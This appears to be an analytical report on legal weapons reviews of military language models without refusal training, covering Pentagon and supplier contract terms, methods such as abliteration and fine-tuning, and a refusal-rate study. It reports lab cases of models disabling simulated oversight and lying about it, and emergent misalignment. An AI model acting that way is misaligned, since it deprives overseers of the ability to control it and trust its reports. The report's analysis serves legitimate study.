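# Reviewing AI models without refusal training before military use

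## What weapons reviews are and what refusal training does

A weapons review is a legal review in which a state checks, before use, whether its forces can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Reviewers developed their methods on traditional weapons. They now also deal with large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Armed forces are acquiring these models for intelligence work, logistics and planning.

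Commercial models refuse some requests, and many of these are routine for a soldier, so some military customers want a model that rarely refuses. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) revealed a Pentagon contract document describing models with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both deny that the phrase is in their final contract.

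Suppose a supplier offers a defence ministry an unrefusing model, meaning one that was never trained to decline requests or whose tendency to decline them has been removed or greatly reduced. It will answer whatever a user with the right login asks. The ministry has to decide whether the forces may use it, and for what. States already have a procedure for decisions like this, called legal review.

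### The legal review and the trials behind it

The duty to review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. When a state that has joined the Protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines "means" as the tools of war and "methods" as the ways forces use them. Most of the law that reviewers apply is international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armed conflict is fought, but Article 36 also covers every other rule of international law that binds the state.

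The authority reviewing a weapon may approve it, halt the programme, demand modifications or restrict how forces use the weapon, according to the ICRC's 2021 factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons*. Goussac and Liivoja argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that restrictions on use matter most for AI, because the lawfulness of an AI system depends less on its design than on the circumstances in which people use it. They think a good review specifies the conditions for lawful use instead of only labelling the system "permitted" or "prohibited".

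Each state reviews its own weapons under a procedure it designs. Some have standing committees with members from the defence ministry, the armed forces and the foreign ministry, while others leave the task to a single department or a military service's senior lawyer. No international body does these reviews. Some of the states that negotiated the Protocol proposed one, but the idea found little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

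The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, yet both review their weapons. The American procedure is older than the treaty; Lawand dates it, along with Sweden's, to 1974. In written answers to a Stockholm research institute, the U.S. Department of Defense described its reviews as a matter of department policy and said that an authorised attorney must conduct them. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, quotes the American position that Article 36 does not reflect customary law, the unwritten law that arises from states' consistent practice. In a 2016 statement that Buchan also quotes, Israel called legal reviews "the best instrument" for making sure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but did not call them a duty.

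Whether these two states could lawfully abandon their reviews is disputed. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions binds them both and requires states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. The ICRC, Buchan, and Goussac and Liivoja all hold that a state cannot meet this obligation if it fields weapons it has never assessed. Buchan considers the resulting duty narrower than Article 36, since it would require a check only before fielding and only against IHL. Goussac and Liivoja, however, see an advantage in Article 1's looser wording, which is not limited to new weapons or to the time before first use and so suits software that changes after delivery. If the United States is right that only its own policy binds it here, the department that wants fewer refusals can also rewrite the review requirement.

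Whatever its basis, a review applies existing law. Goussac and Liivoja call it a procedural mechanism that can help a state comply with existing rules but cannot settle which uses of AI should be off limits or how much human involvement the law should require. If a reviewer finds no legal rule requiring a model to decline a given request or stop on command, the reviewer has no legal standard to apply on that point.

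The facts in a review come largely from test and evaluation, the engineering trials that show what a system does and how reliably. Engineers might report that a recognition system mistakes three in every hundred civilian lorries for military ones. The lawyer then has to judge whether, given that error rate, a commander may lawfully rely on the system in a crowded town, only in open desert, or nowhere. Buchan notes that reviewers need not be technologists, but they must understand how developers trained the system and what the test results mean.

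AI makes this arrangement less reliable. For a conventional weapon, a reviewer can work from measures such as accuracy and error rate. Many AI systems are hard to inspect, so engineers can report their outputs but can't explain them, and Buchan warns that a good record of distinguishing combatants from civilians may then be "more luck than judgement". Performance can also drop when conditions differ from those in the training data, and an adversary can tamper with the inputs. Buchan gives the example of someone changing a school bus's appearance so that a targeting system identifies it as a military transport. Trials under normal conditions might not reveal that weakness, and the lawyer who relies on the trial report would then not learn of it.

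### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it broad knowledge, including some about weapons and violence. They then adjust the model using demonstrations of good answers and ratings from human judges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes the main technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as training a model to produce the outputs that people rate highly. Refusal training is part of this later stage. Developers show the model requests that it should decline and reward it for declining them. They also collect jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around refusals, and train the model to handle them.

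The effect is visible in the consumer version of ChatGPT, which declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. But refusal training makes refusals more likely without guaranteeing them. Users still extract forbidden answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps, and one public contest gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A reviewer who treats refusals as a dependable barrier is therefore mistaken, even when a model's refusal training is intact.

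Refusal training is one of three layers of restriction that people often confuse, along with runtime filters and usage policies. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so its effects are present in every copy of the model. A runtime filter is separate software that checks what users type or what the model produces, and blocks some of it. Whoever runs the service can change the filter without changing the model. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) counted blank replies separately from refusals because they attributed the blanks to filters, which are far easier to change or remove than the model's own behaviour. A usage policy is a set of written rules on what the customer may do. It blocks nothing by itself, so its effect depends on whether the supplier can detect a breach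 and is willing to act on it.

All three appear in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company's account of its deal with the US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War. OpenAI says it is not supplying models without safety training. It runs the service from its own cloud, with classifiers (programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden kinds) that it can update as it likes. The contract permits "all lawful purposes" but rules out some uses, such as having the system independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms.

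Removing one safeguard leaves the others in place. A ministry could persuade a supplier to switch off its filters and find that the model still declines to discuss explosives, because refusal is trained into its weights. It could also obtain a model without refusal training and find that the supplier's filters still block the replies. Waiving the usage policy removes neither the filters nor the trained refusals; it only lets the customer make such requests without breaking an agreement. OpenAI asserts that other AI companies have reduced their models' guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. If that is true, some ministries have models restrained mainly by a written agreement.

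Where the model runs also affects who controls its filters. OpenAI can keep its filters working because the model stays on its cloud. When a ministry runs a model on its own machines, the ministry controls any filter and can delete it without telling the supplier or the lawyers. "This model does not refuse" is therefore too vague a description for a reviewer, who needs to know which safeguards are missing, which remain, and who can change them after the review.

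### Refusing, obeying and being correctable

Refusal is the trait a model shows when it declines a request. Two other traits matter at least as much to a commander. One is doing what the operator meant. The other is accepting correction, which includes stopping when told to, taking new instructions, and not interfering when people want to modify the model or shut it down.

A model can fail at either of these without refusing anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, and nobody could tell until the coin moved. In another experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human judges that it was right, without making its answers more accurate.

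The evidence on whether models accept correction is more worrying. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to reach it "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. This happened in a laboratory, under an instruction that encouraged them to put the goal first, so it is weak evidence of how often models would do this in service. It does show that a model can be willing to do a task and still interfere with the means of stopping it, which a ministry that measured only refusals would miss.

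It is equally possible for a model to refuse every question about targeting but otherwise work as the operator intended and stop immediately when told to. To the armed forces, those refusals are a failure to obey. Removing them could bring the model closer to what its operators want, so a lack of refusals does not imply that a model is unruly.

Removing refusals can weaken human control of a model even if the model remains just as willing to be corrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a system might undermine human control because a person told it to, rather than because of any tendency of its own. If an officer orders a model to hide its activity from a monitoring program, a model with refusal training may decline, whereas one without it will probably obey. A ministry would have to make up for this lost protection with checks on its own staff.

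### Why a lawful system can still escape control

Loss of control occurs when a system acts outside what its operators intend or authorise, and they cannot promptly notice, correct or stop it. Both conditions are necessary. If a model does something unintended but halts when the operator presses a key, it has malfunctioned, and the operator is still in control.

As an everyday example, suppose a shop owner gives an AI agent access to the shop's email and asks it to close old supplier accounts. The agent counts any supplier the shop hasn't ordered from this year as old. It sends sixty cancellations overnight, including several to firms the shop depends on, and the owner finds out the next morning.

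In a hypothetical military case, a headquarters lets a model plan routes for unarmed surveillance drones over one valley, with instructions to keep an enemy brigade in view. The brigade moves, and the model sends the drones after it, across a line the commander had told the staff not to cross. The staff see this immediately, but jamming prevents them from recalling the drones for four hours. By then the enemy has guessed where the next attack will come.

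*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It holds that control depends, among other things, on a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which helps tell these failures apart. The shop owner's loop failed at sensing because nobody was watching. The headquarters could sense and decide but had lost the power to intervene.

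The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It notes that experts disagree widely on how likely such cases are. Neither the shop nor the drones would meet this definition. The narrower sense suits a debate about dangers to humanity as a whole, but a ministry deciding on one system for one purpose needs the wider sense, because four hours without control can lose a battle even if control is restored by evening. Chin and colleagues give the wider sense some support, arguing that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at others, and that AI far short of superintelligence can cause this.

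In the drone case, the system arguably broke no law of war. The drones were unarmed and watched only enemy soldiers, and the line they crossed was one their own commander had set. A legal review could have correctly approved the system, and the headquarters would still have lost control of it. A model can also be fully under control and help commit a crime, as when it helps plan the shelling of a hospital full of patients because an officer ordered it to.

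Law and control overlap where a system applies force. IHL forbids weapons that forces cannot direct at a specific military objective, so a weapon that tends to escape its operators' control may fail the review on that ground alone. Buchan adds that a reviewer who cannot predict how an AI system will behave may have to confine it to stable surroundings or insist on direct human control at all times. In such a review, though, the purpose of control is to keep the system within the law. If losing control would break no rule, as with the drones, the reviewer has no legal ground to demand a recall link that survives jamming.

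In their Lieber Institute article, Goussac and Liivoja describe a weapons review as legal advice that the decision-maker receives alongside technical, operational and policy advice. A finding that the expected use is unlawful should override the other advice. Even if the expected use is lawful, the decision-maker can reject the system because of other problems, provided that someone has tested for them and reported them.

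## How refusals are removed, who has asked for it, and what else changes

### What the Pentagon has asked for

The best-documented demand for less restricted models comes from the United States. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out the Department of War's AI strategy in a memorandum to senior commanders and officials (Department of War, 2026). He told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave its acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He also barred models with ideological "tuning" that keeps them from giving objectively truthful answers.

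Read literally, the order on lawful use concerns only the usage policy. A supplier could comply by removing restrictions from that policy while keeping its filters and the model's trained refusals. According to a commentary on LexBlog, the order means that no usage limits should remain except those in statute. But a soldier whose lawful question is refused has the same problem whatever caused the refusal, and an official who reads "any lawful use" broadly could ask the supplier to remove the filters and trained refusals too.

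Hegseth also wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He lists test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, and a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. He writes that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.

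The 180 days ran out in July. In October the department's contracting office issued templates for buying language models. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes them as a way to carry out White House rules on truthful and politically neutral AI. The lawful-use demand is easier to trace through individual deals, including one that collapsed over it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted contract terms against using them for mass surveillance of US citizens or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department rejected those terms, insisted on "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. By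 then a federal judge in California had overturned the designation, but a second case was still before an appeals court in Washington. The dispute was about written terms, which belong to the usage-policy layer.

The "minimal refusal rates" clause goes further, because it describes how the model itself should behave. The contract document that The Intercept obtained applies the phrase to "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security, and lists testing and refining these models among OpenAI's deliverables. It doesn't specify a method, so OpenAI could have lowered the rate by loosening filters, retraining the model, or both.

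It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause. OpenAI says it rejected the wording when the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, and both deny that the phrase is in the final contract. But The Intercept had asked only for executed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. Both sides had also signed a paper on 6 February indicating that OpenAI agreed to that version of the contract. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed one, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. The 27 February contract, which covers classified networks, has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government has blacked out the text beneath it. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, but outsiders cannot tell whether it got one.

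### What suppliers have agreed to

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the set of technical safeguards around its models, and that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part in the deployment. A spokesman told The Intercept (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*) that the company's tools refuse uses that cross its published red lines. Under these terms, the usage policy is permissive, but OpenAI controls the filters and the refusal training. Full discretion also allows OpenAI to reduce refusals whenever it chooses, so a reviewer can't tell from this term alone how often the delivered model refuses.

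Accounts also differ on what "lawful" commits the department to. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stand today, so loosening them later would not let the department do more with its models. The Intercept reads the deal as allowing any use the government considers legal.

Google's terms appear to give the customer more. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* confirmed through an unnamed source that the department may use Google's Gemini models for "all lawful use", including on classified networks. Axios also cites a report in The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. In Google's commercial service for developers, "safety settings" are adjustable content filters, so the agreement probably applies to these filters and not to the model's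 trained refusals. This is an inference from second-hand reporting, since Google's classified contract is not public. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage". A Google spokesperson said the company still held that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

The most explicit ban on refusals came from a civilian agency, and it never took effect. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy through. Its first draft of a standard AI clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), stated that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies. The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its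 weights, so the ban covered usage policies and filters. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) likewise describes an effect on filters and other guardrails at the inference level, the stage at which a model produces its replies. The draft left it unclear how the ban applied to trained refusals, which also express company policy but which suppliers could have left in place.

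GSA dropped the provision in its second draft, published in June, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October. It still overrides a supplier's policies and terms wherever they conflict with it, according to Wiley's later alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It also requires contractors to tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, according to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA's first draft contained the same duty, so the agency wanted to know about weakened guardrails even while it was proposing to forbid refusals based on a supplier's policies.

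### Four routes to fewer refusals

Lifting the runtime filters is the quickest way to remove refusals and the easiest to reverse, but it may not remove many. When FitzGerald and colleagues put military questions to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it gave blank replies to 12.8% of them, probably because of filters, and refused another 33.5% outright. Most of the models they tested gave no blank replies, so those models probably had no filter to lift.

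Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. If the examples include answers to requests that the model used to decline, it will decline fewer of them. Training on military subject matter does not automatically reduce refusals. EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for military work, and the resulting model, EdgeRunner 20B, refused 96.7% of the test questions, compared with 97.0% for the original.

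Abliteration edits a trained model's weights to suppress refusals without retraining it. Engineers compare the model's internal activity on requests it tends to refuse with its activity on harmless ones, identify the pattern that accompanies refusing, and alter the weights to weaken that pattern. They need a copy of the weights but not the supplier's help or permission. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-20b in 2025, and anyone may edit the copies in circulation. Its promise to the Pentagon about "guardrails off" models covers only what it supplies under that contract.

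A developer can also leave refusal examples out of the later stages of training. This takes the most work and requires either a willing developer or a ministry able to train its own model, but nobody has to remove refusals from a finished model.

How refusals are removed determines which existing test results a reviewer can still use. If only the filters change, earlier measurements of the model's skills remain valid. Fine-tuning, abliteration and fresh training each produce a different model that needs new tests.

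### What the EdgeRunner study measured

The fullest measurements of refusal in military use come from a March 2026 study by FitzGerald and colleagues, all of whom work for EdgeRunner AI. The company sells language models to armed forces, so it benefits if readers conclude that general-purpose models refuse too much and that patching them is a poor substitute for buying a purpose-built one. Most of the study's test questions are private, although US military personnel and civil servants can ask to audit them.

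US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 queries without help from AI. They aimed for questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse. Because they sought out likely refusals, the results overstate how often a model would refuse a soldier in ordinary work. The team also used language models to generate two larger sets, of 1,047 and 1,500 queries. The 1,500 were variations on the veterans' questions, and models' results on them correlated closely with their results on the originals.

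A program flagged replies containing phrases such as "I can't" and counted all others as answers, even if they were wrong. A second language model then sorted the flagged replies into refusals, deflections (vague answers or changes of subject) and admissions of ignorance. The team tried three models as the judge, and any two agreed at least 98.6% of the time. The team checked replies by hand while developing the method but has not yet measured the judge's accuracy against human labels.

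The team tested 31 public models and 3 military ones. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2% of the veterans' queries and OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95.2%. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered 66.7%, more than any other public model. MiniMax M2 deflected 21.3%, so counting only outright refusals would have made it look more helpful than it was. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the queries with its reasoning mode off and only 16.6% with it on, so a refusal rate measured in one mode can be badly wrong for the other. Suppliers have since released newer models, so the ranking is dated.

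FitzGerald and colleagues then abliterated EdgeRunner 20B at many strengths and measured what it lost. The table shows some of their results. Each change is a percentage of the unedited model's score, so a 13% fall from 60 would give a score of about 52. The smallest changes may be noise.

| Veterans' queries answered | Military tasks | General tasks | Truthfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (unedited) | – | – | – |
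| 29.6% | +0.3% | −0.8% | −6.9% |
| 50.2% | −1.1% | −1.5% | −10.7% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% | −13.9% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% |
| 82.7% (heaviest edit) | −34.2% | −10.3% | −21.8% |

Raising the share of queries answered from 3.0% to 69.5% lowered scores on military tasks by an average of 2%, which many buyers would accept. Raising it to 93.1% lowered them by about 14%. The most heavily edited version answered fewer queries than that one and lost a third of its military score. Losses also varied widely by subject. In the version that answered 93.1%, scores fell by 28% on human-resources questions and 24% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft, but only 4% on cyber questions. When the team looked at individual mistakes, they found that the model reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often. They found no major trend that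 would help a user guess which answers to distrust.

Other models may lose more. An abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 95.5% of the veterans' queries, up from 41.8%. Its scores on the general tests fell by 12.3%, including a 27.8% drop on one set of questions that people with doctorates often get wrong.

The truthfulness scores fell first. TruthfulQA, the test used, consists of multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions in subjects such as health, law and finance. By the time the edited model answered half the veterans' queries, its military average had barely moved, but its truthfulness score had dropped by more than a tenth. Arditi and colleagues, who introduced the technique in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), saw a similar drop and attributed it partly to questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are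 close to the topics developers train models to refuse. If they are right, the damage may be concentrated around such topics. It would still matter to an intelligence analyst, whose work involves a lot of enemy propaganda.

This puts the Pentagon's wish for fewer refusals in conflict with Hegseth's wish for objectively truthful models. Harper reports that buyers must now obtain enough information from a supplier to judge whether its model meets the White House's truthfulness principles. A supplier that used abliteration to reduce refusals could find it harder to pass that check. TruthfulQA is only one test and the department may use others, but a ministry that buys an abliterated model has reason to ask for truthfulness scores from before and after the edit.

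The study leaves out most of what a weapons reviewer needs. All the veterans' queries were legitimate, and the team filtered requests for illegal activities out of the set of 1,047, so the results don't show how the edited model responds to an unlawful request. A model that answered every lawful question would get a perfect score even if it would also help plan a massacre. FitzGerald and colleagues also did not test whether the model does what an operator means. Their closest test covered simple formatting instructions, such as using a keyword a set number of times, and the version that answered 93.1% did slightly better on it than the original. They did not test whether the model stops when told to, accepts correction or avoids interfering with monitoring.

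### Whether the rest of a model's conduct changes

Other researchers have studied conduct more directly, though not in military models. The best-known study is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. When they then asked the model a short list of selected questions unrelated to code, it gave hostile or harmful replies about a fifth of the time. For example, it proposed that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who said they were bored. The unmodified GPT-4o did none of this. The researchers called this spread of bad conduct from narrow training to unrelated situations "emergent misalignment".

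The same experiments suggest that training a model not to refuse doesn't necessarily make it malicious. Betley and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, which is close to what a military buyer might order. It complied far more readily than the insecure-code model but seldom produced the hostile replies. The broad misalignment also did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was just as bad. The purpose implied by the training examples seems to matter more than how dangerous their content is. Examples that present violence as part of lawful, supervised operations might therefore carry little risk of broad misalignment, while carelessly assembled examples in which the assistant deceives or harms the person it is helping might carry more. Nobody can be confident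 about either without testing the particular model.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI followed this up in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They produced the same effect with other kinds of bad training data, and in models that had never had safety training. This suggests that later fine-tuning on bad data could also misalign a model built without refusals from the beginning. They also found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to correct a misaligned model, so the fault looks easy to repair once somebody has noticed it.

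These results apply better to fine-tuning than to abliteration. An engineer who abliterates a model shows it no examples of bad conduct, so it has no narrow training to generalise from. The edit could still affect other conduct, because the internal pattern that accompanies refusing may also play a part in caution or in declining to deceive. The fall in truthfulness is consistent with that idea but does not prove it. Researchers have mostly measured emergent misalignment by asking a model questions in conversation, which provides only weak evidence of how an edited model would behave over several hours as an agent with access to a headquarters' software.

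### Should a military model refuse?

A soldier clearing a road might ask how a certain type of home-made bomb is usually triggered, and a model trained for the public may treat this as a bomb-maker's question and decline. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that military action is inherently violent, that soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, and that a model must therefore answer their legitimate questions. This is hard to dispute in cases like the bomb, but it is less certain how common such cases are. One official who spoke anonymously to Vincent complained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform, was slow to work with because it offered no agents and no access to an inbox. That complaint has nothing to do with refusals, though it is only one person's experience.

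Soldiers' need for answers also may not justify removing every refusal. FitzGerald and colleagues propose, in their statement on the study's wider impact, removing only the behaviours that stop soldiers from doing their mission. They would keep many others, in an area that includes harassment, unlawful impersonation and the exposure of personal data. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, which calls for eliminating refusals altogether. The narrower proposal is better, and it would still let the soldier get an answer about the bomb.

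Another argument for removal is that a government should decide what its military's models refuse because, unlike a software company, it answers to voters and courts for what its forces do. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that it was worrying to see private corporations make wartime determinations that are "ultimately state obligations". Khlaaf does not advocate models that never refuse, and also warned that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. The two positions are compatible because a state can decide for itself what its models should refuse. A defence ministry could list the requests its models should refuse, perhaps starting with requests to hide activity from monitors, and pay a supplier to train those refusals in.

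People who cite commanders' accountability also assume that the user is a commander. Hegseth's strategy is to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models. Most of them command nobody, and no superior reads what they type. Advocates of removal can reply that user permissions and logs suit this problem better than trained refusals, which treat a bomb-disposal officer the same as a clerk who has no work reason to ask. That is a good reply if the ministry has such permissions and somebody reads the logs.

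Some officials worry about depending on a supplier that might restrict its model in the middle of a campaign. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, mainly because that model might fall behind its rivals. The remedy he described, buying from several suppliers, also helps if one of them changes its terms, and it doesn't require removing refusals from any model.

The main argument for keeping refusals is that they can interrupt an unlawful or reckless order. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, and when an order needs many people to carry it out, many of them have a chance to object. If a model does the work of a planning staff, most of those chances disappear. Critics respond that a model is a poor judge of legality. A request to rank targets looks the same whether the list came from weeks of surveillance or from a guess, so the model will block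 some lawful requests and help with some unlawful ones. Users can also often get around a refusal. The critics are right on these points, so refusals should not be the main safeguard. But these points are a weaker reason for removing refusals completely, because even an unreliable refusal can make a hurried officer stop and think, and it leaves a record that an investigator can find later.

Opponents of removal also argue that an enemy who stole a model without refusals would have an assistant that declined nothing. FitzGerald and colleagues accept that a model good at military work needs strong protection, whatever data its developers used. But an enemy can already remove an open-weight model's refusals by abliteration, so a thief would mainly gain the military knowledge, which would be worth stealing even from a model that refused.

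Finally, a supplier that keeps its filters running can notice misuse that the customer would prefer to overlook. OpenAI says its cloud arrangement lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects its red lines. If the ministry takes over the filters or switches them off, that check ends. Khlaaf, who doubts that the check was ever very useful, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that independent assessment would serve the public better.

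## What a legal review asks, and whether a language model falls under it

Suppose a defence ministry wants to install a language model on the classified network of a large headquarters. The supplier has removed the model's refusals, and the ministry would run it on its own machines with no runtime filter. The model would summarise intelligence reports, propose targets for an officer to approve or reject, and operate other programs on the network, such as the message system and the software that assigns drones to missions. A lawyer could plausibly classify it as part of a weapon, as another kind of military equipment, or as office software, and that classification determines whether it gets a legal review.

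### What sets off a review

Lawand recommends a procedure in which whoever studies, develops, buys or modifies a new weapon must submit it to the reviewers. Norway and Sweden also let their reviewers start a review themselves. The ministry should have a product reviewed while it is still considering the purchase, and in any case before it signs the contract, so that it doesn't pay for something it can't lawfully use.

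A weapon counts as new if the state is acquiring it for the first time, even if other armies have had it for years. The U.S. Army's current regulation, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), explicitly covers off-the-shelf purchases and rapid fielding. The state must also make its own assessment. Lawand rules out relying on the manufacturer's view of the law or on another state's review. In a 2016 document that Buchan quotes, Britain's defence ministry says it reviews equipment even if another country's forces already use it. A supplier's assurance that its model is lawful, or an ally's approval of the same model, would therefore not replace the state's own review.

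Software can also come under review long after a government first obtained it. Buchan gives the example of surveillance software developed for the police, which needs a review once the state decides it would be useful in war. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that a ministry bought for drafting letters and whose users later began asking it about targets. But lawyers may never hear that a general-purpose model is being used for targeting, because staff can start doing so by typing a different question, without the kind of decision that can prompt a review when a state adapts police software for its army.

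Reviewers were mostly chosen with conventional weapons in mind. The committees described in Lawand's 2006 guide, which the ICRC was updating in 2016, still give a good idea of the traditional expertise. Belgium's committee includes a military doctor, Norway's draws on operational planners, logistics staff and defence researchers, and Sweden's includes weapons researchers and an international lawyer from the foreign ministry. In the US Army, a central legal office usually does the reviews, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by the army officers McKee and Colclough. Buchan notes that even a commander in the field may carry out a review with a legal adviser's help, but doubts that the two would know enough to review complex AI.

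None of these people will see the headquarters model unless a procurement official thinks it might be a weapon or something close to one. Lawand advises officials who are in doubt to ask the review authority.

### Weapon, means, method or office software

Article 36 covers weapons, means and methods of warfare but defines none of them. Buchan writes that lawyers widely accept that a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which IHL defines as acts of violence against the adversary. The headquarters model produces text and operates programs, so it isn't a weapon in that sense, but it could still be part of a weapon system. In a joint paper that Buchan quotes, the Netherlands and Switzerland include any "integral element" of a weapon, such as a targeting sensor built into a missile. Buchan treats the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as one weapon system because nothing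 interrupts the sequence from identifying a rocket to firing at it.

The model's ability to operate other software is therefore legally important. If the ministry let it send coordinates straight to a launcher, it would be part of a weapon under the reasoning about Iron Dome. Requiring an officer to approve each target removes that direct link. But a system administrator could restore it by changing one permission, so a reviewer needs to know which programs the model can reach before deciding whether it is part of a weapon.

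A method of warfare is a general way of fighting, such as high-altitude bombing or attacking with swarms of drones. A means of warfare, in the definition Buchan uses, is equipment that isn't itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Decision-support systems are software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. Most of the disagreement about them is over whether they fit the definition of a means of warfare.

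The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) told the Stockholm institute that its policy does not specifically require reviews of new methods of warfare, and Buchan adds that it doesn't review means in general either. Its definitions of a weapon depended on harm. The Army limited a weapon system to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". The Navy also included components that a weapon needs in order to operate, but excluded the ships and aircraft that carry weapons. If a bomber doesn't count as a weapon, software that suggests where to send it is unlikely to count as one.

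The rules have changed somewhat since then. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* lists a 2020 edition of its acquisition directive. According to McKee and Colclough, the directive now requires information systems as well as weapons to comply with the law of war, whereas the edition the department quoted in 2017 mentioned only weapons and weapon systems. The headquarters model is an information system, so the department would have to make sure it was lawful. But the three questions its reviewers ask, discussed below, are still about weapons.

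The narrow view limits how much lawyers must review. Headquarters run on software, and if everything that helped an attack counted as a means of warfare, even weather forecasts and spreadsheets would need legal review. Its defenders can add that a person decides whether to attack, and that other lawyers already advise that person. US policy requires legal advisers at all levels of command, and the Lieber Institute's *2023 Law of War Manual Revision* (2023) describes new American guidance on the precautions forces should take to verify a target. But an adviser working during an operation can't run the trials needed to find out how often the software is wrong.

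Much of the debate concerns Lavender, a system Israel used in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. According to the press reports Buchan relies on, Lavender combines data from many sources to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, as possible bombing targets. Analysts check the suggestions, senior intelligence officers decide whom to target, and planners choose the time and the weapon. A related system called Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and another called Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes so that forces can strike them there. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

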